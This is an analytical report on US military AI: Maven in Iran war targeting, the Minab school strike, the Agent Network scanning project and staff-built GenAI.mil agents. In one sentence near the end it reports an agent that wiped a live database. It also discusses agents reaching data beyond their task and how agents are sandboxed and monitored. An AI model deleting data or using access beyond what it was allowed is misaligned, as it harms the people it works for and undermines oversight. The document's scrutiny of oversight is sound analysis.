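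Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models could play a larger role in analysis by helping analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Finding patterns over time would be valuable because no person can remember thousands of detections. But if the vision software regularly mistakes one kind of farm truck for a launcher, the language model may find a false pattern of launchers gathering at harvest time and produce a plausible explanation for it.

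Developers have also begun building on Maven. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes Agent Network, a Pentagon project that works on top of the platform.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps could use Maven to match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the cell in Iraq.

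A hundredfold difference in staff is notable even if the comparison is rough, but AI does not account for all of it. Networks, sensors and databases improved over the two decades between the two groups, and much of Maven's contribution is putting existing data on one screen. CSIS does not report whether "match" refers to speed, the number of targets or the accuracy of the decisions. The comparison is also between a corps in an exercise and a cell in wartime Iraq. The result predates much of the language-model layer, so it is poor evidence of what agents contribute.

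Claims about speed have weaker support. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. The public accounts do not specify which part of the targeting cycle the official meant or include the measurements behind either number.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. On a 100-hour job, software that cut the gathering from 97 hours to 7 would make the whole job ten times faster without shortening the 3 hours of analysis. Another fivefold gain would bring the job down to 2 hours, which is less than the original analysis took. The language model would then have to do some of the analysis, or people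 would have to do less of it.

(Cukor was giving a rough impression, and the NGA official may have meant a different task.)

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the public numbers measure staff, speed and volume, not rigor or judgment. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, concluded in a March 2026 report that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested, and warned that reviewers may come to defer too readily to the software. The Pentagon could test for both problems by giving reviewers a set of targets that includes known errors and counting how many they catch with and without Maven. It does not appear to have published such a test.

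### From thousands of users to a program of record

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to expand Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September 22 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

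Mazol linked the latest growth to the Iran war. The war may well have increased demand, but growth seems to have continued at about the same pace or slowed slightly. Palantir had claimed that the user base was doubling every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 by January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by September, compared with the reported "more than 100,000."

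The number of users is also a poor measure of how people use Maven, because a person who files a daily report and a person who selects targets both count as users. Ahead of a training event in August 2026, the Marine Corps reported that about 5,500 Marines had used the platform in the previous month, a more informative figure than the number of people with accounts. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps also replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application.

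The U.S. Marine Corps announced in September 2025 that a new contract gave all Marines access to Maven (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). But according to Terrill, until October 1, 2026, the license covered only certain commands and only the military's secret-level network. The new license covers the whole service, including reserves, on any network a user may access.

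On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record and, within 30 days, to move its oversight to the CDAO. Since 2022 the CDAO had paid for the licenses and managed text functions, while the NGA handled imagery work, including the computer-vision models. Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, to consider moving Maven permanently to a possible new office for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's long-running effort to connect the sensors and forces of all the services and allies.

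The deadline for the change was the end of the fiscal year, September 30, 2026. No public announcement appears to confirm that the department met it, but its budget request and organization are consistent with the change. The department's 2027 request included $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform, and the November press release carried by Soldier Systems Daily lists Maven among the programs that the renamed Super Intelligence Office supports. Of the systems with agent features examined so far, Maven has moved furthest from prototype toward permanent funding.

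### Targets in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, with Maven's help. Stanley reported more than 2,000 munitions delivered to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and later reported 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The pace fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to roughly 330 a day for the next three days, then stayed near 320. Much of the first day's total therefore probably depended on targets the military had prepared before the war. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not show how it arrived at the baseline. The number of targets a force can strike in a day also depends on its aircraft, its missiles and target lists built up over years.

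Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. However, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while its fixed targets come from lists that people have compiled over many years. Maven might help decide when and how to strike a building on such a list, even though it didn't find the target.

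Accounts of the language model's part differ considerably:

- Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarized relevant documents.
- Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a syndicated news report, states that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
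- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, describes Claude as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes furthest, reporting that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. If Claude read the files on 1,000 listed sites and put the most important at the top, one reporter might call that summarizing, another ranking and a third suggesting targets. But summarizing, ranking and drafting legal justifications differ greatly in importance. A summary can leave out the one sentence that matters, but an officer can still open the original file. A ranking affects which files the officer opens first, or at all. A drafted legal justification is an argument for a conclusion, so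 it could make a weak case look as if someone had already examined it.

None of the published accounts includes a prompt, an output or a log from Maven. The most cautious reading is that Claude helped staff get through documents and identify or prioritize sites of interest. There is no good public evidence that it acted as an agent in these strikes or that it could order anything.

Sources also disagree about which model deserves the credit. Stanley's court statement supported the government's effort to end a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI, which makes the Grok model. Terrill and Common Dreams report that Stanley credited Grok with helping deliver the 2,000 munitions, but Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes the statement as crediting Maven as a whole.

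The dates support Arab News's version. On February 23, five days before the war, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. The Pentagon was seeking alternatives because of a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, but Michael later said that connecting a new model to classified networks took a lot of work. Claude probably did most of the language-model work at the start of the war and Grok joined later, though Grok could conceivably have been running in Maven within days of the deal. By June, Grok was in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", according to Stanley, who did not explain what it did for any of them.

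More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 12 to ask what AI had done in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. They also asked whether AI had identified a particular school as a target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

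The school stood next to or inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post investigation, reports that satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a preliminary military inquiry reportedly traced the strike to outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still classified the building as a military site.

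Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told reporters in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, according to the Oman Observer. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed people. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone did.

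Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have found the school. That is plausible if someone has instructed the software to search for schools, but less convincing if the software ranks entries from an official database without checking their accuracy.

According to The Decoder's summary of a later Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems did not share data. Maven's main purpose is to bring such scattered information together, but a platform with 179 data sources, or many more, can still miss a note in a system not connected to it.

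In July, CNN cited three sources who said that staff received alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence and that commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. CNN later reported that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. The sources also said there had been no full review of the intelligence, and they called the lack of one unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

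If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly identified the weakness in the record and people overrode it, so it is hard to attribute the error simply to AI. Maven may still have contributed, because a platform that can process so many targets can add to the pressure to supply them quickly. The design of the alerts can also matter, since a platform can either let a commander dismiss an alert and continue or lock the target until someone has checked a recent image. The public accounts do not establish whether the platform with the alerts was part of Maven, or whether someone using Maven's map could see them.

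In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. This is compatible with the earlier sources, since people could have put the site on a list years ago and Maven could have moved it up the list on February 28 using the same outdated record. David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said he believed a person made the final decision. That fits CNN's account of commanders approving the strikes, but it was his opinion, not the result of an investigation.

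No published finding shows whether Claude handled the file on the school, whether it wrote a summary that a reviewer read, or how highly Maven ranked the site. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had released no findings, though an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. Some of these questions could probably be answered from Maven's records if the platform stored what each reviewer saw.

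A separate investigation of Maven's earlier record, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence for supporters' claims that Project Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published a version titled *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) that focuses on early use in Somalia. A rise in deaths after new software is introduced does not prove that the software caused it, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. The early tools also had no language models. Still, if better identification were enough to protect civilians, the benefit should have started to appear in places like Somalia.

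## Agent Network and continuous scanning for targeting options

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on June 25, 2026. Its agents would "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's launch release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They would do this without anyone asking a question first, whereas in the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, nothing happens to a detection until a person selects it on the map.

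### The launch and the schedule

The CDAO leads the project, one of the seven Pace-Setting Projects, with three regional headquarters: Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America and the Caribbean. The department credited Palantir, which provides the command-and-control software that underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a startup that provides the orchestration. The department also mentioned "frontier AI companies" but did not specify whose language models the agents would use or what the work would cost.

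It is unclear what began on June 25. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the office had rolled out only one of the seven projects, GenAI.mil. The CDAO site lists the launch of Agent Network under 2026, without an exact date, and names only Indo-Pacific Command as a partner. It describes a phased approach, beginning with an agent framework and "initial targeting agents within the first year".

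That year ends in January 2027 if it began with the January strategy, or in mid-2027 if it began with the June launch. Either way, the project could be on schedule in December 2026 with no targeting agents in use. That is hard to reconcile with the launch release, in which Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale". The CDAO home page describes the project as "agent development and experimentation", which seems more accurate.

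Secretary Hegseth's strategy had required the intended users to demonstrate Agent Network by early July. The launch came about two weeks before that deadline, but the release does not describe a demonstration. No public report since then appears to describe staff using Agent Network in a test, exercise or operation. Harper's account of a September conference, where Stanley and another senior official praised Maven at length, does not mention Agent Network.

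The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. In April, Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy for intelligence, had praised a team working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that include AI, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. His remark suggests that the test methods were unfinished two months before the launch. The department does not appear to have published any results.

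### Lumbra's software

Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, and Michael Hiebert, a former special forces officer, founded Lumbra in 2025. Brown, who had run counterterrorism operations, told Tarabay (2026), in *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom*, that clues to terrorist plots were always buried in the mass of data. "We always knew we were missing something," Brown said. This is probably the best argument for continuous scanning, since a search finds only what somebody thought to look for.

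The company's platform, LumbraOS, has three main parts, as described by Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*:

- Nebula runs the agents and traces each claim they generate back to its original source, so that an expert can check it.
- StarChart links facts from different datasets in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the connections between them, and tags them by sensitivity.
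- Astrolabe enforces rules on the agents, measures their performance before deployment and then monitors them for alarming behavior.

Customers can assign different companies' models to different tasks. That would help a headquarters that suddenly loses access to one model, as Indo-Pacific Command did with Claude.

According to Lumbra's recruiting notice *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform*, Nebula's agents call tools in long chains and reach data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. The agents also have short-, medium- and long-term memory. A scanning agent needs memory to connect three trucks it found today with three trucks it found last Tuesday. But if it wrongly recorded Tuesday's trucks as missile launchers, it might keep using the mistake as evidence for weeks.

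Tracing claims to their sources helps guard against invented facts, but it is less useful when the source is wrong. Official targeting data reportedly listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a citation would have led the reader to an authentic but outdated record. Citations also cover only the claims that agents present, so they can't alert a reader to a report the agents passed over.

Wheatley reports that Lumbra won a multimillion-dollar contract with an unnamed intelligence agency two months after launching the platform and had agents running on a top-secret defense network within six months. In November 2026 it raised $25 million in a round led by the investment firms Point72 Ventures and Ansa Capital. This private funding shows investors' confidence, not a Pentagon commitment to Agent Network. The account of the intelligence agency work comes from Lumbra itself and concerns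 a different customer.

Lumbra's marketplace listing for *Nebula* advertises "human oversight on every agent action". Continuous scanning would be impossible if a person had to approve every database query, so the phrase presumably means that people can inspect a log of the agents' actions. That would put them on the loop for most of those actions.

### When nobody asks the question

A planner who asks a chat assistant a question has already decided what matters and is waiting for the answer. With continuous scanning, the software has to filter new information by importance, decide whether to interrupt someone or hold the item for later, and put together the options. People still influence these decisions through standing instructions and settings, but they may have chosen those weeks earlier for a different situation. For example, an agent told to look for threats to ships may never report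 signs that the enemy is pulling back.

The settings involve an unavoidable tradeoff. Suppose a headquarters receives 200,000 new reports, images and messages a day, and 20 of them deserve a commander's attention. (The figures are invented.)

| Setting | Important items flagged | Important items missed | False alerts | Time to review all alerts at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of important items and 0.1% of the rest | 18 | 2 | 200 | About 18 hours |
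| Strict: flags 60% of important items and 0.01% of the rest | 12 | 8 | 20 | Under 3 hours |

At the sensitive setting, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent still means that 11 of every 12 alerts are false, and a tired officer will soon start dismissing them. The strict setting is much easier to work with, but it misses eight important items a day, and the staff would have no obvious way of finding out. The Pentagon could measure the miss rate by running the agents on a month of old traffic in which analysts already know what mattered.

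Limited computing power could lead to stricter settings. If a language model read all 200,000 items with some background material, at 5,000 tokens each, it would process a billion tokens a day, about half of what Maven's users together were processing on the top-secret network in June. Harper reports that James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, called computing power "one of our biggest challenges" in September because classified data needs secure data centers. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned centers under a program called AI Arsenal. Until it has more capacity, the department would probably screen out most items first with a filter that needs less computing power, such as a keyword search or a small model. Neither a capable model nor a person would then see the rejected items.

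### An illustrative alert

The department has not published Agent Network's design, so this example is an illustration, and all its details are invented.

At 2:14 a.m., a headquarters receives a report about a satellite image taken at 12:30. The image shows three large vehicles outside a coastal warehouse, and image-recognition software has labeled the vehicles "possible missile launchers".

A filter compares the report with a standing instruction to watch for missile threats to ships and scores it 0.65 out of 1. Any score above 0.5 prompts an agent to search for related information. The agent finds an intercepted radio message from the same area, a three-week-old report that lists the warehouse as suspected military storage, and an American destroyer 60 miles away. These findings raise the score to 0.85. Reports that score above 0.8 go straight to the officer on watch, while lower-scoring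 ones go into the 6 a.m. summary.

A second agent looks up the nearby forces and drafts three options. An aircraft could strike the vehicles in 18 minutes, a drone could get a better picture in 25, or the destroyer could move out of range in an hour. The software sorts the options by speed, which puts the strike first. Forty seconds after the report arrives, the officer's screen shows the headline "Probable missile launchers within range of destroyer" above the three options.

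The officer opens the sources and finds that the radio message came from a harbor office and was about a late delivery. The officer sends the drone, which finds three trucks loaded with pipe.

The software was fast, but the image was already 104 minutes old when the report came in, a delay that "within seconds" would not include. "Possible" became "probable" before the officer saw the report because the agent treated an unrelated message as confirmation. The officer caught the error by taking the time to open the sources, although the headline and the order of the options discouraged doing so. If the score had been 0.79, the officer would have seen nothing until 6 a.m. That wait would have been harmless in this case, but it would have been disastrous if the launchers had been real.

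### What the official assurance covers

The Department of War wrote in the launch release that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". In the example, the software never selected or struck a target on its own. It still greatly influenced the outcome, because selecting a target is only one of several steps that lead to a strike.

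| Step | Meaning | In the example | What the published wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating | Putting something forward as a possible target | An agent flags the vehicles and attaches a strike option | Not ruled out; presenting options may well include it |
| Ranking | Putting targets or options in order | The software lists the strike first | Not mentioned |
| Selecting | Choosing a particular target to act on | The officer could have taken the strike option forward | The software may not do this "autonomously" |
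| Approving | Authorizing the use of force | A commander with the authority would have had to permit the strike | Left to commanders, who are in charge of "every decision" |

The wording rules out a system that chooses a target and attacks it with no person involved. It resembles the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the assurance amounts to a statement that Agent Network is not such a weapon. Having this in writing is useful, but the word "autonomously" could still allow an agent to do all the choosing. If an agent shows an officer a single target and the officer clicks to accept it, the department could truthfully say that the officer selected it.

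The project seems to be largely for nominating and ranking targets. The CDAO plans "targeting agents", and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the department wants human-supervised agents to support "predictive targeting", but doesn't explain the term. It could mean forecasting where a known launcher will go next, which could be checked against a later image. If it means forecasting which people or places will become threats, a reviewer would have much less to check, because the nomination would depend on something that hasn't happened yet.

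The promise about "every decision" cannot be true of software that scans continuously, because when a filter discards a report, no commander is in charge of that decision or knows about it. A narrower promise, that commanders approve every strike, would be easier to keep and verify. The department could strengthen it by recording the nominations that agents considered and dropped, and the options they left out.

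### Can the models do the work?

Vishal Sikka, a computer scientist and former SAP executive, argued in July 2025 that some tasks people give agents require more computation than the agents' language models can perform. Defense One's report on the launch, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, raised this argument.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that performs the same sequence of calculations for every token it generates. The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. In the standard design, the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work for a long text of N tokens grows roughly with N².

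Sikka combines this with the time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more steps. For example, some problems that a program can solve in about N³ steps are ones that no program can always solve in about N². If the number of steps a model can take grows only with N², there must be tasks on which it cannot always be right, however well its developers trained it. Sikka concludes that people should use "extreme care" before applying language models to work that requires accuracy.

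An agent that had to match 20 aircraft to 20 targets with the least total flying time would have about 2.4 quintillion possible assignments to choose from. A model that performs 200 billion operations per token would need about 12 million tokens to check them all, even at one operation each. A short, immediate answer would therefore be partly a guess.

The agent can instead call a program that runs a standard assignment algorithm, which finds the best match in roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps and takes a fraction of a second. Sikka's limit applies to the model, but not to the solver, which is ordinary software outside it. The model still has to describe the problem correctly to the solver, as Thunderforge's agents must for a simulator. Real missions are also harder to plan. When aircraft share tankers and have to arrive in a certain order, there may be no known method that is both fast and sure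 to find the best plan.

The model can also do more computation by writing more tokens. The limit applies to each token, so a thousand tokens of intermediate work provide roughly a thousand times the computation of one. This is consistent with Defense One's summary of Sikka, in which the trouble arises when a task is too complex for the tokens available. Delivering options "within seconds", as promised, limits how many tokens an agent can write. At 100 tokens a second, it can write 1,000 in ten seconds. Several agents can work in parallel, but that helps only if the task can be divided.

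Checking results helps most when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with the fuel for a proposed flight. No program can check whether the vehicles at the warehouse are missile launchers without a clear picture of them, however much computation it uses.

Sikka's argument is a good reason not to trust a model's unaided answer to a hard calculation, but it is a weak objection to Agent Network as a whole. The theorem proves that models cannot do some tasks, but it does not show that matching a report to a watch list is one of them. It also does not show that a model must make up an answer, since the model can call a tool or decline to answer.

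METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs and editor of a publication about agents, told Defense One he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database, and said the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

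METR's figure is for tasks with checkable answers that a model completes half the time. If failures came at a steady rate, a model with a 27-hour limit at 50 percent would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Judging one incoming report takes far less time, and a good model might get 99.9 percent of such judgments right. With 200,000 reports to judge, it would still get 200 wrong a day.

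## Agents that military staff build for themselves

By mid-April 2026, while Agent Network was still in development, people across the US military had built more than 100,000 agents of their own. They used GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives the Pentagon's roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. During the Iran war, specialists at one command also built tools in the Maven Smart System for their colleagues.

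### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon's generative AI portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had also planned to add Claude, until their dispute with Anthropic. All three models have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

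Before the GenAI.mil portal opened, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference that 1.7 million had used the portal by September 22, 2026. But only about half a million of them seemed to use it "pretty much every day", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

Other accounts blur the difference. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called all 1.5 million people "daily users", three times the number Mazol gave three months later. Around the start of July, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said more carefully that over half of the department's 3.3 million users had "touched" the portal (reported by GovCIO Media & Research). Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*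 (Graham, 2026) relayed a much higher figure from a top official. It is hard to see how 2 million people could use the portal in a week if only 1.7 million had ever tried it, so the two officials were probably counting different things.

### Building an agent without code

On March 10, 2026, Google added a tool called Agent Designer to the portal. Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool helps them work out what they want and then builds the agent. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly 2026), lists uses such as drafting background notes for meetings, writing award submissions and breaking a large project into a checklist with deadlines. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds turning images into memos and analyzing financial data, and says staff can share their agents with their teams for "immediate deployment".

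By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). The Pentagon counts a session each time one person uses one agent. Each agent averaged about 11 sessions, including any in which its builder was only testing it. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions a week, most of the others probably saw very little use.

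Users were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week. The portal had about 1.2 million users by then, so at most 15 percent of them used an agent in a given week, even if each session came from a different person. The rest were chatting with a model or not using the portal at all. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later Defense One page sponsored by Google, reports more than half a million agents but gives no matching session count.

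Some of these agents may be only saved instructions that a chat model applies to each new document. The Pentagon has not published a breakdown of the agents by type.

The most popular agents draft routine staff documents, such as after-action reports on the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Users are supposed to review the drafts before submitting them. Although the portal is meant for office work, planners use the staff estimates to judge whether a course of action is possible.

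Evidence of the benefits is mostly anecdotal. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that staff could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but this was an illustration rather than a measurement. Another senior official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, which he did not identify, and a week later called it their best in five years. Glassman also said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, which he compared to those from replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026)).

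Measuring everything would be hard, but the department could easily time a few common jobs with and without an agent and count the corrections. It has good reason to, because Glassman linked the push for AI to the loss of "really, really good people" through a resignation program, and those people may be the ones who would have noticed a mistake in a draft.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

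US Transportation Command, or Transcom, transports troops, cargo and patients around the world for the rest of the military. When the war with Iran began, its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building to the operations center floor, next to the people directing the movements. Operators brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first working version of a solution, which they improved with the operators' feedback.

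They produced about 33 applications in the first two weeks, Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The specialists deployed them all in Maven, which also has its own tool for building assistants, Maven Agent Studio. The total includes dashboards, so many of the 33 were probably not agents. Samuelson described two that used AI to read or summarize information:

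| | State Department cables | Daily movement summary |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hundreds of pages of diplomatic cables, as they arrived | Aircraft movements and cargo flows from the past 24 hours |
| Steps | Read every cable, pick out those likely to affect Transcom and summarize them | Review the data and work out what moved and what was late |
| Output | Reports and answers to questions, for example about bases or limits on overflight | A summary for the commander, Gen. Randall Reed |
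| Human role | The command's political adviser uses the results | Reed asks what happened and reads the answer |
| Time | No figure | About 15 seconds, against hours for four or five people |

The cable tool is closer to an agent, because it monitored new material and generated reports without being asked. The most serious mistake it could make is leaving something out. Suppose a government announces, near the end of a long cable about trade, that aircraft carrying munitions may no longer cross its territory. If the tool misses the announcement, the adviser has no reason to open the cable, and a planner may route a flight through closed airspace. A tired person skimming hundreds of pages could miss it too, so the tool might still be an improvement. As with Agent Network, a test on old material would show whether it is.

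The movement summary has a different weakness, which is that a "late" flight can be defined in more than one way. If a flight due at 6:00 has engine trouble, staff might reschedule it for 9:00. If it then lands at 9:00, it is three hours late by the original schedule and on time by the new one. People compiling the summary would probably notice the difference and explain it, but software applies whichever definition its builders chose, and they may not have thought about the choice. An ordinary database query can count late flights exactly, so the safest design would use a query to count and a language model only to write the sentences.

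If four people used to spend three hours each on the summary (the hours are a guess), the tool would save a busy headquarters 12 hours of work every morning, minus the time spent checking its work. But this estimate comes from the official whose team built the tool, and no public test appears to have compared the tool's summaries with the ones people wrote. Some of the prototypes were still in use in the fall, which is modest evidence that operators found them worth keeping.

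These tools had one clear advantage over most agents on GenAI.mil, because the specialists who built them sat near the users and could hear about a wrong number and fix it the same day.

### More options for mobility and nuclear planners

Transcom also uses AI to plan ahead. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that the command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread out its fuel stocks during the war. Reed said "smart" systems helped staff see what was happening and develop options faster.

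In a joint interview with Adm. Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command and its nuclear forces, Reed said AI uses weather and sea conditions to predict where Transcom can speed up cargo, where cargo will slow down and when a route has to change. AI also helps Transcom generate transport options "faster and sooner" for Correll, so he can develop his own plans earlier. For example, if Transcom finds three ways instead of one to position refueling aircraft for a bomber mission, Strategic Command can consider more departure times and routes.

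DefenseScoop's headline for the interview, *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), is a stronger claim than either commander made. They spoke of "AI and machine learning" in general, and their examples concerned routes, weather and managing aircraft and other assets. That description could also fit forecasting programs and route optimizers that use no agent or language model. The commanders gave no figures for the number of options, their quality or the time saved.

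Correll said his command would be "very deliberate" about technology for nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop for decisions. As with Thunderforge, software could still narrow the options before he sees them.

### Army Cyber Command's protection team

Army Cyber Command is preparing agents that work directly on its networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, to develop agents for a few specialist jobs. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank told a conference that by October the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. These teams defend military networks against intruders and are normally made up of people.

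According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents first train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no damage. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Eubank said that the command treats each agent like a beginner and loosens the limits as the agent learns, and that none had "strayed" so far.

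A security agent differs from a drafting agent mainly in that its mistakes are harder to undo. A user can delete a bad draft, but if a security agent wrongly flags a server as controlled by an intruder and disconnects it, the soldiers who depend on that server lose it at once. Waiting for approval would prevent that but could give a real intruder more time. Eubank did not specify which changes the agents may make without approval.

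Giving agents permission gradually is sensible, but an agent with a clean record on ordinary traffic might still behave badly during an attack, when everything on the network looks unusual. The task force has few enough agents to watch each one, while the more modest agents on GenAI.mil are so numerous that each gets much less attention.

### Why local agents are hard to govern

Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said that Marines who previously couldn't write software are now building tools that can read their email. "The agent has access to everything the Marine has access to", he said, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*. Under least-privilege access, an agent would have access only to what it needs for its task.

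Suppose a supply sergeant builds an agent to write a weekly report on broken vehicles. The report requires only one spreadsheet, but the agent can also open the sergeant's email and a folder of medical records. One week the agent finds a truck with no driver, looks for the reason and puts a soldier's diagnosis in the draft. The sergeant removes the diagnosis, then shares the agent with six colleagues who don't know that this can happen. The Pentagon's and Google's announcements leave open whether a shared agent has its builder's access or that of the person using it. If it has the builder's access, colleagues could see records through the agent that they could not open themselves.

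The agent can also change without anyone testing it again. The sergeant might add a line to the instructions in May, and Google might update the model in August. By the next summer, the sergeant might have moved to another post, leaving someone who has never read the instructions to rely on the report.

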